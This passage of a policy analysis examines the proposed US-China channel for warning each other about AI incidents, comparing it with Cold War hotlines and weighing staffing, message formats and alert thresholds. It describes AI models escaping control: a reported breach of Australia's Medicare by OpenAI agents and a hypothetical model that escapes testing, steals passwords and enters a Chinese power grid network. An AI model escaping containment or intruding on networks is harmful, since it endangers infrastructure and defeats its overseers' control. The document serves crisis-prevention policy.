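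The texts also differ slightly on the dialogue that is to accompany the channel. In the American version, the two countries had already established the dialogue and would meet again "by November 2026", while in the Chinese version they were agreeing to establish it and would meet "in November". The difference was probably unintentional, but it shows that each government wrote its own account. By contrast, Obama and Putin issued a joint statement on the 2013 cyber arrangement, so the two sides started with the same text.

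### What is public and what is not

At a gala in New York for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents and said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

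The table sets out what the two governments and Bessent have said in public about how the channel will work.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | The two governments will set it up | The office at each end, and whether anyone will be on shift at night |
| What triggers a message? | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; Bessent speaks of a serious incident involving the sender's own models | The threshold, and whether theft, misuse or a near miss would count |
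| How soon must it go? | Bessent wants notice to be swift | Any number of hours, and when the clock starts |
| In which language? | Nothing | Whether each side writes in its own, as Washington and Moscow do |
| Must a government send a warning? | They agreed to set up a channel | Whether using it is a duty or a choice |
| Must the receiver reply? | Nothing | Any duty to acknowledge, answer or act |

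Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the gap over triggers and notices within hours of the announcement. Almost eight weeks later, EconoTimes found no public information on the staffing, the threshold or what should happen after an alert. The governments may have settled more in private, which would not be unusual, but AI companies would need to know at least some of the terms because they cannot report an incident promptly if they don't know that it qualifies.

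The phrase about a government's "own models" is the most informative thing Bessent has said. It suggests that each government would report its own side's accidents, but it leaves hard cases open. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, and a gang in a third country uses it to attack American hospitals, it is not obvious that the model is still China's to report. Bessent's description also does not clearly provide for the victim's government to send an inquiry if it notices an attack first.

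In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria either country could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. That seems right, and a channel without such criteria might even add a new danger. Suppose Chinese engineers found an American model in a power company's network and no warning had come. If officials in Beijing believed that Washington had promised to report accidents, they could take the silence as a sign of a deliberate intrusion. But under a vague agreement, the Americans might only have judged the incident too small to report.

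### The Shenzhen meetings and the military talks

Trump and Xi were due in Shenzhen on 18–19 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It would have been a natural place to settle the details of the AI channel, since the next AI exchange was due that month. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for that exchange. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a statement on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, but the meetings do not appear to have produced an agreed text on how the AI channel will work. By early December there was no public sign that the channel had opened.

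China has continued to support the idea in general terms. Two days after publishing its list of results, it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). As with nuclear weapons in 2024, Xi has endorsed a principle, but his officials have so far said little about procedure.

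The two militaries are separately negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that they had been discussing better communication channels before the Washington summit, and the Chinese list included a promise of the memorandum "as soon as possible". The talks then slowed. Tserkovny's *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreement within the American administration, not Chinese reluctance, caused the delay. The negotiators had hoped to finish around the time of the Shenzhen summit. China's account of the maritime talks that ended on 20 November did not mention the memorandum.

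If the report is accurate, Washington was the slower side this time, contrary to the usual account of the hotlines. American officials who doubt the value of a military memorandum may also doubt an AI channel, especially one that could require them to tell Beijing about a failure at an American company.

### Why it matters that the Treasury led

The NRRC is part of the State Department, which helped lead the AI talks of 2024. In September 2026 the Treasury took the lead, and Berkowitz reports that creating the channel was a focus of Bessent's pre-summit meetings with the Chinese.

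This had advantages, since Bessent and He met often and their presidents trusted them. A channel may also have been the only AI measure that a trade delegation could agree on in a weekend. It does not slow either side's AI development, so Bessent could offer it while Trump continued to resist calls for a slowdown, which he said would help China catch up.

The arrangement also ties the channel to trade, the most contentious part of the relationship. In the Chinese list, the AI item is on the same page as a $30 billion tariff reduction. Elmgren and Koh warned in their earlier proposal that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with other bilateral mechanisms. Russia did something similar when it made its New START notifications depend on American policy in Ukraine. If the tariff deal broke down, either government could suspend the AI channel with little immediate harm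 to itself.

Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other. There are some signs that both are worried. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a particular concern, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Alarm over Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to a limited group, seems to have moved the US administration towards closer oversight. Each government may worry mostly about its own country's safety, but that is enough to make a warning from the other worth having.

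The Treasury could still hand the work over, and various designs for the channel would give the American end to the State Department. The obvious counterpart at the Chinese foreign ministry is Sun Xiaobo, whom Elmgren and Koh identify as both the head of arms control and the coordinator for AI affairs. In November 2023 he held the first US-China arms control talks in five years, so he would already know some of the people on the American side.

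Until then, American officials would probably have to improvise a warning. If a model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, the quickest way to warn China might be for Bessent to phone He Lifeng, a senior official who knows him and has access to Xi. But the company would first have to tell Bessent about the escape, and He Lifeng would then have to find the engineers who could block the model.

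## What would have to change for the centre to carry AI warnings

A notification centre exists to make that kind of improvising unnecessary. To carry AI warnings as routinely as launch notices, the NRRC would need an agreed trigger for sending them, staff who understand AI models, a line to Beijing and a quicker way of hearing from companies. Researchers have published several plans for meeting these needs since 2024. Under most of the plans, Washington and Beijing would stay in contact about AI accidents, but the plans differ on how much the two governments should promise each other and which officials should do the talking.

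### Why some warnings work

The table compares six kinds of warning. It leaves out the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, because most of its column would be blank.

| | Missile launch (1988 agreement) | Good-will message (2001) | Cyber message (since 2013) | Nuclear weapon accident (1971 agreement) | Reactor accident (1986 convention) | Medicare breach (2026) |
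|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any launch of a long-range missile | None; the sender chose | Incidents "of national concern" | Possible detonation that risks nuclear war | Release that may cross a border and matter there | None |
| Who knows first | The armed forces planning it | The US government | Usually the victim | The weapon's owner | The plant's operator | The developer, after about 54 days |
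| Authority to send | Standing, since 1988 | Deputy secretary of state | Senior officials, case by case | National leaders, over their hotline | National government | The company |
| Format | Date, launch area, impact area | Free text | None made public | None set | Eight items | Free-text email |
| Speed | At least 24 hours before | Apparently the same day | Weeks in 2016 | Immediate, on paper | "Forthwith" | 83 days after the intrusion |
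| Means of checking | Early warning systems | Television, intelligence | Own logs, but no test of a denial | Own sensors, in part | Radiation monitors abroad | The agency's own tests |
| Legal basis | Binding agreement | Good-will clause of 1987 | Presidents' joint statement | Binding agreement | Binding convention | No clear duty |
| Routine traffic | Thousands of other messages a year until 2023 | The same busy line | About four cyber messages a year, on lines with other work | Unknown | Tests and exercises | None |

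The launch notice has the best record, and the good-will message of 2001 at least went out on a very bad day. In both cases the sender was reporting its own decision, so it did not have to investigate before writing. The receiver could check the message against something it could observe, and the sender lost almost nothing by being honest. The staff at both ends also used the line every day.

A legal duty and a detailed format don't replace these advantages. The reactor convention has both, yet no country admitted to being the source of the 2017 ruthenium cloud.

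An AI accident lacks most of these advantages. The government would be relaying a company's incomplete account, the receiver could not check whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and honesty could harm the company. A government can easily supply only the daily practice, by putting the link in an office that already has other work.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Al-Sayed (2026) objects mainly to the dependence on companies. She points out that in arms control, the body responsible for an action also produces and understands the information about it. She calls the NRRC model "pointless if not accompanied by state regulation of AI companies".

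Even without a reporting rule, the link would not be entirely pointless, because OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour in 2026 without any clear duty to do so. But OpenAI took 29 days to write to Australia after recording the Medicare breach, far too slow for an emergency. A short federal rule requiring developers to telephone one US office within a few hours of losing control of a model would probably make the link more useful than any new equipment would.

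Al-Sayed also worries that a link between states would draw attention away from the companies whose failures caused the incidents. This might happen if the link followed the rule on the Moscow line, where everything sent is confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. An AI agreement could keep the messages confidential and still leave the company answerable to regulators for the incident.

### How much should the governments promise?

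Ruhl's proposal, an AI version of the 1971 accidents agreement, stays closest to the Cold War original. It would cover civilian and military systems, and the two countries could communicate over a new line or their existing ones. He expects prevention to fail sometimes, so he wants governments to have a way to contain the consequences. In 2024 he thought such an agreement could avoid the dispute over advanced chips and win support on both sides. The US National Security Commission on AI had suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

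Elmgren and Koh propose a less demanding channel that would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, and would carry only factual, technical information. They limit it to the United States and China because those two countries lead in the most advanced AI and because every extra member brings another political agenda. The two governments would argue elsewhere about who was to blame and how to regulate AI. Elmgren and Koh want both governments to recognise the channel formally and to provide for its renewal.

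They would also keep it in civilian hands, since they expect military institutions to be more sensitive to political shocks. Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, would instead set up a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen (2026), *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One government could use it to tell another that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

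Elmgren and Koh seem right that states are less likely to stop answering a civilian channel during a quarrel, but it could still happen, since nobody in Beijing answered the leaders' hotline in 1999 or 2001. Military officers will also probably help decide whether to retaliate for an apparent attack, and in 2001 it mattered that the American message went to the Russian Defence Ministry. A civilian channel would therefore need a rule that its staff forward serious warnings to the military at once.

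The proposals also differ on whether warnings should be mandatory. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September agreement as a confidence-building measure. It has no means of enforcement or verification, and would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sees this as a strength. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it supports crisis channels but warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies.

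A duty to report accidents wouldn't limit AI development, since companies could still build what they liked. The record of launch notices also suggests that binding duties are more reliable than voluntary ones. Russia stopped its voluntary notices under the Hague Code in 2008 but kept up the binding ones, and China gave Washington a full day's notice of a missile test in 2024 but very little in 2026. Still, a duty with a vague trigger would be easy to evade, as the reactor convention has been. The two governments could begin with easy binding duties to keep someone on shift, test the line and acknowledge every message within an hour. Sending a warning could stay voluntary until they had agreed on what should trigger one.

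Agreeing on triggers will take meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, argued as the September summit ended that the two countries "need a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. They borrow the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which they take as evidence that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it is regular, narrow and beneficial to both.

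The reviews might be the most useful part. Russia and Norway held two meetings after the rocket alarm of 1995, and Russian officials reacted calmly to a similar launch four years later. An AI accident would probably leave more confusion than a rocket launch, so the engineers on both sides would have more to explain to each other.

The work on definitions would begin to answer Christopher LaRoche's complaint, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the two countries have no shared criteria for telling an accident from an attack. The Center for American Progress likewise asked the two sides to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026). They already have material to work from. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a template from sources including the OECD's AI incident reporting framework.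 China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a framework in 2025 that grades AI risks and covers loss of control.

### Doubts about who would be on the line

Two months before the September summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in a Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that even a crisis management mechanism was more than the talks could reasonably produce next. They proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, with neither side asking for concessions in return. But they allowed for a commitment to make contact between meetings about urgent matters.

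The two presidents then agreed to set up a channel, which was more than MacCarthy and Schonander had expected. But by early December there was no public sign that it had opened, so their caution still looks reasonable. The modest exchange they had in mind would also help a warning link, because specialists who had compared test results for a year would understand each other's messages much faster.

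By one account, the 2024 Geneva talks went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* says instead that generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council ran the channel, and that neither side had enough technical capacity. On either account, the two delegations could not have discussed a malfunctioning model in detail.

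The same analysis finds no American agency clearly in charge. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models lack power and the officials with power lack expertise. CAISI has the most experience of testing models, but it depends on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has a small staff and little background in AI. The State Department's arms control bureau would naturally handle the arms control part of a dialogue, though perhaps not talks about testing and releasing commercial models.

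This gap matters less for a warning link than it would for an agreement on testing models. A watch officer needs only permission to send a message and the telephone number of someone who understands the problem, not power over a model's release. But one office has to give that permission, and while several agencies are competing to lead on AI, each may resist letting another give it. Asia Society expects even a layered, flexible arrangement to take at least one to two years.

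### Four places to put the link

The governments could use an existing line, add to an existing office, build a new office or simply exchange telephone numbers.

| Arrangement | Legal instrument | Staff and skills | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing link to Moscow | None needed, though a joint statement like that of 2013 could add a format | Present watch officers, with AI specialists on call | China is not on it |
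| An AI desk at the NRRC, with a new link to Beijing | Executive agreement with China | A Mandarin linguist on every shift, with AI specialists on shift or on call | Officials in Beijing may lack the authority to answer |
| A separate AI centre | Executive agreement, plus money and preferably a statute from Congress | A new round-the-clock watch, with staff from the State Department and CAISI | Too little traffic to keep people in practice |
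| A multilateral list of contact points | Political commitment, as in the OSCE | One office per country that always answers, and a small team to test the list | No agreed triggers, and some contacts will be much better than others |

Extending the Moscow link to AI warnings would cost almost nothing and would cover a dangerous case. Al-Sayed points out that an AI agent might get into military or nuclear command systems, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. A quick message about an escaped American model could matter a great deal if the model had reached Russian command networks. But the most advanced developers are in the United States and China, so a link that excludes Beijing would miss the foreign government most likely to have an accident to report.

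An AI desk at the NRRC would fill that gap while using the centre's existing shifts, back-up sites and procedures. Filling one seat on every shift takes five people, so adding a linguist and an AI specialist would require about ten new staff. Having the specialists on call would be cheaper and might work better, since no single person would understand every kind of incident. Asia Society notes that five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI) let CAISI evaluate their models, so CAISI's staff should know whom to telephone at each company. Meta, which disclosed an incident in 2026, is not among the five. If a model had revealed nuclear weapons knowledge, the right adviser would probably be at the Energy Department, whose laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting since 2024.

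The Chinese end is harder to arrange. Elmgren and Koh suggest the foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before their release. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but has little technical expertise. Asia Society adds that the ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct other agencies, whereas threat assessments from the CAC probably reach the top leadership quickly. The foreign ministry could therefore sign the agreement, and the CAC could staff the Chinese end around the clock. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would want it to take part as a state body.

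Beijing might still stay silent for political reasons. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University whom Baptista and Chen quote, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with Washington until the leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A written link partly solves this problem because a notification, unlike an unanswered telephone call, can convey the warning before the leaders decide, provided someone in Beijing reads and forwards it. The officer on shift would only have to acknowledge it, which the leaders could authorise years ahead.

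Freeman's point is more troubling for messages from China to the United States. If a Chinese model escaped, a Chinese officer would need permission to admit it and might well wait for the country's leaders to decide. Either government could also shut the link during a dispute, although regular tests would at least reveal the closure before an emergency.

A separate centre could recruit people who work with AI models all the time. In Elmgren and Koh's sketch of an AI Risk Reduction Center, the director would come from the State Department and the deputy from CAISI, much as the NRRC has a diplomat and a military officer in those posts. They propose regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in use. But a separate centre would have to pay for its own night shifts and secure lines, and it might receive only a handful of serious messages a year. If it relied on CAISI, it would also be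 exposed to the sort of political trouble CAISI had in 2026. The case for a separate centre would be stronger if governments started announcing risky AI tests in advance, as they do missile launches, because its staff would then have steady work.

The change that would have helped Australia the most is a list of contact points, since OpenAI's email about Medicare went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Such a list needs no treaty, and the OSCE and the IAEA have shown how to keep one up to date by testing whether people answer. The obvious group to start with is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that China is not a member. A list also would not settle which incidents deserve a call or what the person who answers should do next.

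The desk at the NRRC looks like the best of the four options, mainly because AI warnings would be rare and its staff would have other messages to handle between them. A contact list could supplement the desk at little extra cost and reach the many countries that would never have a dedicated line.

### A one-page message

Suppose a model that an American company is testing escapes on a Friday night and gets into the network of a power company in southern China. The developer notices at 09:10 UTC on Saturday and phones the US government at 09:50. At 11:30 an AI desk at the NRRC sends Beijing the message below.

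| Field | Entry | State of knowledge in the first hours |
|---|---|---|
| Message | First notice, urgent; next update by 13:30 | Known |
| Kind of event | Suspected loss of control | Partly known |
| Intent | Under investigation; the State Department knows of no US agency that ordered this | Partly known |
| Developer | Company A, United States | Known |
| Time discovered | Saturday, 09:10 | Known |
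| Time it began | Unknown; earliest trace so far is Friday, 22:40 | **Unknown** |
| Cause | Unknown | **Unknown** |
| Networks affected in your country | Remote-access servers of one power company in Guangdong; possibly others | Partly known |
| What the system is doing | Has copied passwords; aim unclear | Partly known |
| Damage | None visible to us; please tell us what you see | **Unknown** |
| How to recognise it | Fourteen source addresses, with times of contact, attached | Partly known |
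| How to block it | Block these addresses and replace remote-access passwords | Partly known |
| Can the developer stop it? | Stopped in its own data centre; copies elsewhere unknown | **Unknown** |
| Request | Acknowledge by 12:30 and forward to the power company | Known |
| Technical contact | Name and telephone number, day and night, English and Mandarin | Known |

The developer and the US government could complete only five of the fifteen fields with confidence, and none of the five concerns what the model is doing. A useful form therefore has to accept "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise officials would be tempted to wait until they could fill in the rest, as OpenAI did for four weeks with the Medicare breach. Al-Sayed sees another benefit in agreeing on short, fixed formats, because it makes governments think about technical and organisational problems early. They would have to find out,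 for example, who answers the technical contact's telephone at night.

American officials may object that the message reveals too much about the model's abilities, but the power company's logs would already contain much of the evidence, and the form leaves out the model's name, how it works and which software flaw it used. Chinese engineers might need a description of the flaw to keep the model out, but the same description would help Chinese hackers use it elsewhere. The two governments could agree to share the addresses and passwords first, and details of a flaw only when nothing else would stop the damage. The form is also awkward for the receiver, because it confirms that an American company's computers may now hold the power company's passwords.

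A government that had attacked the power company deliberately could fill in the same form. Chinese engineers could check the addresses against their own logs, but officials in Beijing should read the "intent" field only as a claim. Over the following days, an honest sender could support the claim by giving Chinese specialists the developer's records of the test and letting them question its engineers. An attacker could fake some of this evidence, but faking all of it consistently would be difficult.

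Accepting the message should not oblige Beijing to drop its investigation or give up its right to respond. If it did, attackers would have much more reason to send one.

### When events outrun the watch officer

In this example Beijing gets its warning 2 hours and 20 minutes after the developer notices the escape. That would be quick for a government, but it could be too slow for an incident between automated systems. Baptista and Chen report that Jiang warned automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond by itself to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before any watch officer could write a message to interrupt the exchange.

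Technical teams' computers could exchange the addresses and times automatically, without waiting for the officer, while people prepared the rest of the message. This would save the engineers time, but it would also pass on mistakes instantly, and a person would still have to vouch that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

Restraints agreed beforehand would probably help more. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher who took part in the same US-China dialogue as Jiang, proposes that only humans should be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments kept to that rule, the most dangerous kinds of retaliation would require a human decision, and a message that took two hours might still arrive before that decision was made.

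### Where to set the trigger

A trigger that catches more real emergencies also produces more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that developers report 1,000 suspicious events to the US government in a year, and 10 of these turn out to need urgent action in another country. For each event, officials have to decide in the first hours whether to send a warning, before they know whether it is one of the 10.

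| Trigger (all numbers illustrative) | Real emergencies caught, of 10 | Harmless events that also meet it, of 990 | Total warnings | Share that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: the model is in a foreign critical network and the developer cannot stop it | 4 | 2 (0.2%) | 6 | 33% |
| Middle: the model has entered any foreign network without permission | 7 | 20 (2%) | 27 | 74% |
| Low: the model has escaped its test environment | 9 | 99 (10%) | 108 | 92% |

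Lowering the trigger from high to middle catches three more emergencies and adds 18 false alarms, or six for each extra emergency caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only two more and adds 79 false alarms, or about 40 for each. False alarms are so numerous because harmless events are much more common than emergencies. If 50 of the 1,000 events were emergencies, the middle trigger would produce 35 real warnings and 19 false ones, which most governments would probably accept.

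The NRRC could easily handle 108 messages a year, since it handled about 5,000 in 2022. Recipients would have more trouble with them. A power company whose engineers had needlessly disconnected equipment a dozen times might ignore the next warning. Officials in Beijing might also wonder whether Washington was sending so many warnings to hide a deliberate attack among them.

Sorting the messages by urgency would ease the problem. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers that determine when governments would use the channel and how it would work in each case. Even two tiers would help in this example. Events that met the high trigger would go out as urgent warnings, about one every two months, and the other 102 would go to technical teams as routine notices. Those notices would also keep the line in regular use and show each side what the other's ordinary accidents look like.

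But the routine notices would include five of the nine real emergencies that the low trigger catches. Someone on each side would have to read the notices the same day, compare them with local logs and have the authority to declare one urgent. That person would have to be a specialist in how AI models behave, and neither the NRRC nor any office in Beijing is publicly known to have one on shift.
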